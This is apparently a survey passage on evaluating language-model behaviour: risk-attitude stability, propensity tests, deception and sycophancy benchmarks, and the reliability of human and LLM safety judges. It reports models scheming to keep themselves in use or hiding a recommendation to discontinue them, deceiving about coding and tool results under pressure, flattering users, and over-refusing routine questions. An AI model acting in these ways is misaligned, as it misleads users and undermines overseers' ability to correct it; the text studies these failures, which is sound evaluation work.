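Some runs with other instructions are still useful, because developers edit their prompts and replace their models. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models often met requirements that the prompt left unstated. But prompts that left requirements unstated were twice as likely to get worse results when the prompt or model changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, because models have trouble following long lists of instructions and the requirements can conflict.

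## Experiments that change the situation the model is in

Stability means that a model behaves the same way over repeated runs and over changes that should not matter, such as rewording. Consistency means that it behaves the same way when the situation itself changes, for instance when more money is at stake or someone else bears the loss. A bank's chatbot should treat a customer the same way whether she types her question in one sentence or three, but it may reasonably be more careful with a £50,000 transfer than with a £50 one.

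Consistency is not always desirable, but evaluators rely on it whenever they test a model in one situation and draw conclusions about another.

### A gamble with an average payout of ten tokens

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, studied both properties in models' attitudes to risk. The team, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, told models that they were playing a game and offered them two options. One was a gamble that paid 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise, and the other was a fixed number of tokens for certain. (These tokens are play money, not the pieces of text that a language model processes.)

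The gamble pays 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral player looks only at the average, so it takes a sure 11 but turns down a sure 9. A risk-averse player might accept a sure 8 to avoid the chance of getting nothing. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, made each offer 50 times, and fitted a curve to how often the model accepted. The amount at which the curve reaches 50% is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treats as equal to the gamble. A certainty equivalent of 8 means the model gives up 2 tokens, or 20% of the average payout, to avoid the risk, an amount economists call the risk premium.

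A neutral model scores about 9.5 on this scale instead of 10, probably because it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when the two options tie at 10.

The table shows how much the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens, for four recent models. The first row gives the standard deviation over repeated runs, and the other rows give the difference between the most extreme versions.

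| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Rewording the prompt | 0.86 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Adding a sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Swapping the order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Showing the offers together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |

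Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in the paper's table, where higher numbers mean more variation, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. The other three hardly varied. However, the rows for rewording and added sentences exclude the 20% of versions that deviated most, so a few wordings may have had larger effects.

The 0.31 for Opus 5 applies to a single pass through the offers. An average over 50 passes should be accurate to about 0.04, but showing the eleven offers together instead of separately moves that average by almost one and a half tokens.

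Some of the added sentences arguably changed the situation as well as the wording. One told the model that its tokens would convert to compute credits, and the researchers counted any response to this as instability. Elsewhere in the paper, they promised the model extra processors specifically to change the situation. Part of Opus 5's apparent instability may therefore be a response to the stakes.

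### Higher stakes and other people's money

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes by offering models gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, with equal odds. Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium rose from about 10% to 24%, meaning it would accept about $7.6 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to a premium of about 8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

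Sol and Gemini had hardly reacted to rewording, so a model can be stable under rewording and still be inconsistent in other ways. Bad arithmetic probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the prompt stated the gamble's average payoff. If a company tested an investment agent with $1,000 and then gave it a retirement fund to manage, the agent could be much more cautious than the test suggested.

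This caution may be reasonable. Most people would gain more from their first $5 million than from their third $5 million, so they have good reason to prefer a sure $7.6 million. The researchers did not try to distinguish a dislike of risk from a belief that each extra dollar is worth less than the last.

They also changed who would receive the tokens. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.1 when playing for itself, 8.0 when playing for a person and 9.5 when playing for another AI. Kimi K3's fell from 9.6 for itself to 7.8 for a person. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when playing for a person. Sol and Sonnet 5 were among the four that made no distinction.

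In a further experiment, the researchers attached consequences to the tokens. The final number would determine how many extra processors an AI received, or how strongly its later responses were steered toward helpful behaviour. A person would receive $10 per token. Twenty of the 42 comparisons showed a reliable change, 18 of them toward caution. Opus 5 became about one token more cautious when its own steering was at stake, while Sol did not respond to any of the consequences. The researchers don't claim that the models believed the payouts were real.

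### Realistic cases and model profiles

Mikaelson and colleagues then replaced the game with 13 short scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or investing a teachers' pension fund. Seven concerned an AI's own position, including its computing resources, tools and freedom to act. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 had a risk premium above 20% in six scenarios, whereas Sol and Gemini exceeded 20% only for the pension fund.

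One scenario offers an AI two systems of oversight. Under the first, it may make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review. Under the second, it has an even chance of being allowed 80 such decisions or 10, an average of 45. In one run, Opus 5 chose a fixed 14 over the gamble. It wrote that oversight catches its errors and that it does not value independence for its own sake. Gemini and Sol, offered a fixed 34, reasoned that the gamble had a higher average and took it. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not give the real causes of a model's choice.

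The payouts in these scenarios come in different units, so the researchers first measured how each model responded to bare numbers with the same average and spread. They then measured how far each of 21 situations, including the token games, moved the model from that baseline. Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in any of them. Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted only on the pension fund. Opus 5 shifted in nine of the 13 scenarios, always toward caution, and it shifted most when its own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power was at stake. Its shifts in the token games are very small on this scale, since one and a half tokens is less than a tenth of the gamble's 20-token range.

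The models therefore have distinct profiles. A single number describes Sonnet 5's profile fairly well, but describing Opus 5's takes a list of situations. Mikaelson and colleagues propose using the profiles to predict behaviour in new situations. A good check would be to build a profile from some of the scenarios and see how well it predicts behaviour in the rest.

Opus 5.5, the next model in that family, refused so many of the questions that the researchers excluded it from the main analysis. In the oversight scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. This effect of order is hard to explain as good judgement about the situation. Opus 5 had never refused, so someone who chose Opus 5.5 based on Opus 5's profile would have been badly misled.

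### One rule applied everywhere

OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They have also become more stable. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate the average payouts and choose the higher one, a method that gives the same answer however the question is worded.

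Several findings support this hypothesis. Older models were closer to neutral when the format made the calculation easier, for example when they saw all the offers at once or wrote out their reasoning first. In four of seven model families, the situation strongly affected the older model but hardly affected the newer one. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted in 13 situations and GPT-4o in ten, but their successors shifted only in the pension fund situation.

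When the older models chose the option with the lower average payout, it was usually because of the story rather than an arithmetic error. Most of them stated the average payout in at least 93% of these cases, and they rarely got it wrong. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

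Models can also be stable when they follow a rule other than maximising the average. In three scenarios, a low outcome would trigger a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models tended to be risk-averse there, and rewording moved their switching point by at most 6% of the range. In three others, the low outcome was just a smaller quantity, and rewording moved the switching point by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation lets it settle on one rule, whichever rule that is. Six purpose-built scenarios are weak evidence for this. The changes with financial stakes also show that Sol doesn't maximise the average everywhere.

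If the hypothesis is right, 20 gambles with the same result may be one calculation repeated 20 times, which would be weaker evidence of a general trait than 20 different signs of caution. The results would help predict other choices with stated numbers, but not whether a coding agent will delete a failing test to finish on time. The researchers warn that gambles may not predict how agents behave in safety-relevant settings. All their gambles also had even odds, while safety work often concerns unlikely disasters.

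### Goals and pressure in agent tasks

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) studied behavior closer to what safety evaluators worry about. They put 23 models into 11 simulated settings where an AI could do something people would not approve of. In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently, over 628,653 runs.

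Giving the AI a goal, or making its goal conflict with what people wanted, had the most consistent effects. In 92% of the cases where one of these changes made a clear difference, it increased the unapproved behaviour. Threats to replace the AI had less consistent effects, and whether the behaviour would achieve anything hardly mattered. Adding irrelevant material to the setting increased the behaviour in Anthropic's models but reduced it in Meta's.

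Järviniemi and colleagues report changes in rates rather than the rates themselves, which depend on how hard the evaluator looked. At first they saw almost no unapproved behaviour, so they altered the settings until some appeared. Tuning a scenario this way can produce a false explanation. Suppose an evaluator keeps adjusting a scenario in which the model faces replacement until it misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because she chose a version that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat in it. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features. They still doubt how well their results carry over to ordinary use, partly because some models remarked that they were being tested.

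Assigned goals also had a large effect in a study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave older models 400 workplace tasks. With no assigned goal or pressure, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. With a long-term goal, such as making sure the company keeps using them, the rates rose to between 74% and 81%. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

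The scheming rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. In a sample that people checked, their judge missed no scheming, but only 83% of its flags, and 83% of its verdicts overall, were correct. Those figures are possible only if it flagged practically every run in the sample, so the check gives no evidence that the judge can recognise an innocent run. The increase from about a quarter to three quarters is more trustworthy, because the scenarios and the judge were the same for both rates. But a model that pursues a goal from its instructions may be obeying them more than acting on any wish of its own.

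Pressure can have a much larger effect in other tests. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of software work, pressure raised GPT-5.5's rate of active deception from 2.5% to 55%, and the average over seven models from 50% to 68%.

### Whether honest models stay honest

If models have a general disposition to deceive, the ones that deceive most in one kind of task should also tend to deceive most in others. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this. It uses 1,532 tasks in two versions, one routine and one with an inducement to deceive. The inducement could be pressure, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. For example, an editor might warn the agent that it will be replaced if it misses a deadline. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which four of the nine models deceived, first in the routine version and then with the inducement.

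| Model | Reporting tool results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

Inducements raised the rate of deception for every model on every kind of task, but by very different amounts. In routine long tasks, Grok 4.5 looks far more honest than Opus 5, but with an inducement it deceives more often.

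One can rank the nine models on each kind of task and correlate the rankings, as Hartshorne and May did with children's results on different honesty tests. In the routine versions, the three rank correlations are 0.38, 0.53 and 0.75, which suggests that some models are generally more honest than others. In the versions with inducements, reporting and long tasks still correlate at 0.67, but coding correlates at −0.13 with reporting and −0.30 with long tasks. Nine models from five developers are too few for precise correlations, and several models deceived in nearly all the long tasks, so their order there is partly due to chance. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that a model with a good record in routine coding will report its progress honestly under pressure.

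Other kinds of deception were more consistent across situations. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models made public promises in games and could then break them, and lying rates changed by less than 3.3 percentage points when the number of players rose from three to five. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny customers something they were owed. The researchers first confirmed that the agent knew what the customer was owed, to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. Some of the 18 models rarely lied because of the incentive alone, while others did so in several of the eight types of business.

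### Flattery over a long conversation

Conversations change a model's situation gradually. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models gave sycophantic answers to medical questions in 2.5% of single exchanges and 7.0% of conversations with several turns, with increases in four of the five models. In *FIGS* (2026), a test with five user messages per conversation, only 6% of the sycophantic failures came in the model's first reply, compared with 20% if they had been spread evenly. The test increases pressure and flattery as the conversation goes on, which explains some of the delay, but a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all the failures.

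Length alone doesn't seem to cause inappropriate agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation, with no information about the user, reduced inappropriate agreement slightly, by 1.45 points on average. Adding a profile of the user increased it in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 points. An evaluator who only pads her prompts with neutral text to imitate a long conversation could therefore miss the problem.

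### What models report about themselves

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than building scenarios, but the answers are often a poor guide to what it does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how far 25 models agreed with statements about four personality traits with what they chose in scenarios based on the same statements. The self-reports predicted behaviour poorly, and the models that rated themselves highest on a trait often did not rank highest for it in the scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found similar results with other tasks, even though the models' self-reports were stable.

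*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that the questionnaires are at fault. Broad personality traits predict specific acts only modestly in people too, so a question about a specific behaviour might predict that behaviour better. Whether the model answers and acts in the same session could also matter, because its earlier answer may influence what it does.

Past choices may be more useful than self-reports. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others in tasks designed to reveal their preferences than in games where they had something to gain. But estimates based on their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another. Both games were social dilemmas, though, so they were fairly similar.

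### Three views of what there is to estimate

Psychologists argued for decades over whether people have general traits, and evaluators can take similar positions on models. One position is that evaluators should average over many situations, as Epstein averaged over days, because a single scenario is too peculiar to be informative. This suits a company that knows roughly what its users will do. The rankings in the routine DecepEval tasks partly support this view. But an average can hide large differences between situations. Grok 4.5's six rates in the table average 35%, although it deceived in 3% of routine long tasks and almost all long tasks with an inducement.

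Mikaelson and colleagues prefer to report a profile of a model's behaviour in each situation, and Järviniemi and colleagues want to measure how behaviour responds to each feature of a situation. A company could learn from a profile that it shouldn't put Grok 4.5 under deadline pressure. A profile requires many more runs than an average because each situation needs its own estimate, and it may not help with new situations that it doesn't cover.

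A third position is that there is no general disposition to estimate, because a model's conduct depends on whatever its prompt contains. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral benchmarks assume models have stable values or character. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews work by Rozen and colleagues, who found that the apparent coherence of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. Opus 5.5's refusals, which depended on the order of two options, also fit this view. If it is true, a bank can still measure a failure rate over a defined set of requests, but it has no grounds for expecting the same rate in its next product.

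An evaluator could compare the three views by testing many models in many situations, running each test several times, and holding some situations back. She would first predict a model's behaviour in a held-back situation from how the other models behaved there. If adding the model's own average from the remaining situations greatly improves the prediction, that favours averaging. If adding its responses to particular features, such as a conflicting goal, improves the prediction more, that favours profiles. If neither helps, even though the model behaves the same way each time she repeats a situation, that favours the view that it has no general disposition, at least across those situations.

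The existing evidence fits profiles best, since goals and inducements changed behaviour in fairly regular ways while the models' rankings shifted. But a conflicting goal changed most models' behaviour in the same direction. This regularity helps predict which situations are dangerous, but is less useful for telling which model is safer.

### When behaviour should change

An evaluator shouldn't count every change in behaviour against a model. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' settings, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unapproved behaviour. Some recent Claude models almost always complied when their goals did not conflict with the user's, but when the goals did conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first. The researchers think this may be a sensible response to a tense situation, although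 it raised the measured rate of unapproved behaviour.

A model can also be too consistent. Gemini and Sol treated their own freedom from human review like play money, as a number to maximise. Many people would want an AI to be more careful about human review than about a game. By contrast, a user's profile should not affect whether a model agrees with a false statement, and the order of two options should not affect whether it answers.

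Before the test, the evaluator can write down which features of the situation should change the model's behaviour and in which direction. She can then score it as good judgement if the model is more cautious when a customer's savings are at stake, and as a failure if it changes a medical answer after some flattery, even though the model is behaving inconsistently in both cases.

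## Studies of the people and models that score the answers

Deciding in advance which changes in behaviour count as failures helps only if someone can recognise a failure in an actual response. A short program can mark exam questions against an answer key, but safety tests usually have no key. A program could search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it would miss polite evasions and count a response as safe if it apologises and then helps anyway. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector of this kind labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Evaluators therefore use people or language models as judges, and they need to know how much a score depends on the judge.

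### Agreement and chance

The simplest check is to give two judges the same responses and count how often they agree. This raw agreement is misleading when nearly all the responses are safe. Suppose two judges each flag six of 100 responses as unsafe, but only one response gets a flag from both. They agree on 90 responses, the one they both flagged and the 89 that neither flagged. But two judges who each flagged six responses at random would agree on about 89 in total.

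Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below it. If each judge flagged half the responses as unsafe, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which 95% of the labels are the same. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two judges who agree 90% of the time do worse than chance.

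Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, and it can count scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

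Both statistics depend on how common unsafe responses are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows how that judge would perform against correct labels in two tests.

| | Half the responses unsafe | 5% of the responses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 49% |
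| Failure rate the judge reports | 47.5% | 9.3% |

Researchers often check a judge on a sample with extra unsafe responses, because a random sample would contain too few of them. For example, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports a kappa of 0.86 between a Claude judge and one person on 185 responses chosen this way. This is good agreement, but a judge with a similar kappa could still nearly double the measured failure rate of a fairly safe model.

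An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result. In the right-hand column, she subtracts the false alarm rate of 5% from 9.3% and divides by 0.85 (the 90% catch rate minus the 5% false alarm rate) to get the true rate of 5%. But this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses as in the check.

### When people disagree

People are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but they disagree with each other about safety, so no judge can agree perfectly with all of them. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared people and model judges on 80 examples. For final responses, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.68, while a model and a person had 0.74. This can happen when the model is closer to people's shared opinion than each person is, though with 80 examples the difference could easily be chance.

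Two or three raters per response are too few to show whether a split vote reflects carelessness or a real difference of opinion. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to tell the two apart by using many more raters. In one of its two parts, more than 100 raters from different age, gender and ethnic groups judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot.

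An invented example shows what such data can reveal. Suppose 50 men and 50 women rate a response, and 40 of the 100 call it unsafe. A majority vote would label it safe. But if those 40 are 36 women and four men, almost three quarters of the women consider it unsafe, and a panel with a large enough share of women would label it unsafe.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found a similar split between groups in ratings of news summaries, a task unrelated to safety. Alpha ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 among experts and from 0.48 to 0.51 among paid online workers, depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating, but never exceeded 0.25 between the two groups. If both groups had been judging the same thing with random errors, agreement between them should have been about as high as agreement within them. The groups were presumably applying different standards, or the online workers had misunderstood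 the task.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that disagreement can be informative when the question is contested, as with hate speech. They warn that model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing people with models can hide real disagreement.

Whether disagreement between raters is error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a bank defines an unsafe response as one containing usable instructions for fraud, a rater who overlooks the instructions has made a mistake. If the bank wants to know how many of its customers would find a response offensive, differences between groups are part of the answer. Asking raters to judge some responses twice would help to distinguish those who hold a stable minority view from those who contradict themselves and so add noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks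 lack this information about their human raters.

### When model judges disagree

An evaluator can easily run the same check on a model judge. Larsen's judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical responses. Haldar and Hockenmaier studied this problem in more detail, though not on safety tasks, by running three open models three times each with the same instructions. When the models judged whether a summary contradicted its article, alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie, alpha was between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

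Random inconsistency is fairly easy to reduce. On the summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised the judges' accuracy, measured against human labels, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes a judge less accurate, but the loss was 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Model judges can disagree about the same responses, and rerunning one judge does not show this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges in a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's responses to 56 requests about violence and other overt harms, and to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the English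 responses about overt harms were safe, with an alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60. On the responses to requests for advice or decisions, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

A single strict judge could produce figures much like these for advice. If five judges called every response safe and the sixth flagged 70% of them, pairs of judges would agree 77% of the time on average, and alpha would be about −0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 did label most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field. Adding more judges won't settle whether that is correct, so the evaluator has to decide whether unlicensed financial advice counts as unsafe and write that decision into the judges' instructions.

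The wording and language of a response can also change the verdict. In one example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too. The study had no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

Judges with similar average scores may also flag different responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three specialised safety judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses, but agreement between pairs of judges (kappa) was only 0.47 to 0.66. Each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. If one model's failures mostly concern fraud and another's mostly concern self-harm, changing the judge could change which model looks safer, even if the overall failure rate barely changes.

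### Safety judges against human labels

A model can agree with experts most of the time and still be a weak judge. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with those of two experts on responses to people seeking mental health support. The paper describes the model as strongly aligned with the experts because its verdicts matched theirs 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

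A jury of LLM judges isn't always more accurate than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Measured against the consensus of human raters, the judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. Voting still protects an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is best. Agreement also varied greatly by question, from 0.97 on whether a response failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion.

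A jury of several judges is more useful when its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes this in its account of a judge's reliability and measures how strongly judges' errors correlate. If the errors of equally noisy judges correlate at 0.5, averaging three judges removes a third of the error variance, and adding more judges can never remove more than half.

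Judges that rely on the same superficial cues tend to make the same errors. Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which adding an apology to unsafe text made safety judges accept it as harmless. They also cite evidence that model judges favour responses from models in their own family, which would give a developer an advantage if an evaluator used that developer's model as the judge.

Of the studies covered here, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the most human labels for comparison with safety judges, at 6,642. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and collected responses from four open models, mostly using methods designed to get round safeguards. They then tested four judges from earlier research. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

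The judges also tended to be wrong about the same responses. Three of them had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but only 17% to 30% on responses that every other judge had got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

But "coin flip" is too harsh a description of how these judges perform in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, because labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. People considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful, so the sample consisted mostly of the hardest cases to judge, responses that a model flags but a person considers harmless.

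Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals, which a judge scores correctly, and 100 responses like those in the study. A judge that is right on 54% of the 100 would be right on 95% of all the responses. But high overall accuracy doesn't make the reported failure rate reliable. An evaluator who used the judge that had flagged all 100 would report a failure rate of 10%, while people would find about 2.2%. The error grows if she tries each request many times and counts it as a failure after a single flag. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that the model has failed.

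### How much of a safety score comes from the judge

Comparing judges shows that they disagree, but not how much their disagreement matters beside other sources of error. Messing measured this with his version of generalizability theory, which he calls total evaluation error. His model breaks each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + item + wording + temperature + judge + pairwise combinations + leftover noise

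The pairwise combinations are interactions, such as a judge being strict only on certain items.

He applied the model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, answered 36 of its demonstration requests. With three cases left out, this gave 141 items, each pairing one request with one model's response. Three model judges rated every item with five versions of their instructions. They rated 94% of the responses safe, and most of the disagreement concerned the rest.

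| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a type of hazard | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The three rows that involve judges add up to 73%. Rerunning a judge on the same item produced a good deal of variation in single ratings, but averaging over 141 items removed almost all of it. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

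That last figure doesn't show that one version of the judge's instructions is enough. The 12.4% for wording by judge means that particular versions made particular judges stricter or more lenient, and these effects cancelled out over the panel. The shares also appear to describe an average over all five versions, because only that reading roughly fits the savings Messing projects. If so, using a single version would make the wording-by-judge part five times as large, and larger than the judge part (62 against 43.8 on the same scale).

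Messing then used a D study to project the standard error of 360 possible designs. The usual design has one judge, one version of the instructions and one run per item. Using three judges and three versions would cut its standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all three judges, all five versions and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Using fewer items and more judges could cut the error by 9% without raising the cost.

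### Why more data made the intervals worse

In Messing's Chatbot Arena test with 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over his whole panel of judges and instructions only 78% of the time.

This happens because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. Suppose one judge's scores are 3 points higher on average than the panel's, and the panel's average is 39%, as in his data. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, an interval from 100 comparisons extends almost 10 points either side and contains the panel's average about 91% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, it extends only about 2 points and contains the panel's average about 21% of the time. The overall figure can be 78% because some judges are much closer to the average than this one.

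Coverage for Messing's corrected intervals stayed at or above 95%. With large samples the intervals were too wide for this target, because they also allow for judges outside the panel. Agreement with people is a better test. Averaging over judges and instructions raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated responses on a scale, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose between two. This is evidence that averaging removes some real error, but plenty of disagreement with people remains.

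Averaging across judges and instructions also makes it harder for a developer to raise its rating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Messing cites a report that Meta did this with 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. He estimates that, on his set of comparisons, picking the best of 27 would gain a developer 56 rating points with one judge and one set of instructions, but only 32 points with all the judges and instructions combined.

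### How far to trust the safety result

If judges' average strictness follows a bell curve, a 95% interval for the judge variance based on only three judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. Messing repeated the analysis without each judge in turn, and the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83%. No single judge is therefore responsible for the result, but we can't tell from this how a fourth or fifth judge would have scored. He treats the judges as chosen deliberately, not at random, so the 43.8% is best read as a description of those three.

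The 141 items are also less varied than they appear, because they come from only 36 requests. If a request is hard to judge no matter which model answers it, the four responses to it are not independent. The calculation would then understate the variation between items and overstate the judges' share.

A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect errors that all three judges share. Messing says that finding out which judge is right requires human labels or items with known answers, and the safety analysis had neither. The 49% cut therefore makes the score more repeatable, but it may not bring the score much closer to what people would say, given how often the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* failed together.

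Messing also had a financial connection to the benchmark, as a contractor for MLCommons, which paid his salary for the work. He discloses this, along with shares in AI companies and a job he has accepted at Google DeepMind. The conclusion that several judges are better than one favours the first version of AILuminate, which used several, but hardly favours later versions, which use a single evaluator that MLCommons trained. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that judges disagree about safety, using other judges and requests, so that finding doesn't depend on his study. The exact proportions he reports do depend on it, and they need an independent replication with more judges.

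### Errors in the answer key

Researchers also test judges on benchmarks with an answer key. Each item contains a request and two or more responses, and the key marks the best one. If the key is wrong about an item, a judge that picks the best response loses marks.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. In their version of item response theory, the chance that a model agrees with the key is

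c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model agrees with the official answer with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second version fits better, which means that stronger models are more likely to reject the official answer.

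Land and Bikel flagged 4% to 7% of the items in the five sets about safety, after removing items on which every ordinary model gave the same answer. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as having a wrong answer key or no clearly better answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it classified the key as wrong in 95% of those with a clear verdict. GPT-5.4 reached these verdicts after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Land and Bikel reviewed some of the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the key too readily.

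Some of the problems come from how benchmark makers produced the answer keys. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o applied written criteria to decide which responses were acceptable, and people checked only about half of them. A judge can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with GPT-4o. Other items have no right answer. In one, which Land and Bikel removed before the analysis, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses are refusals based on misreading the question as a request for help with domestic violence.

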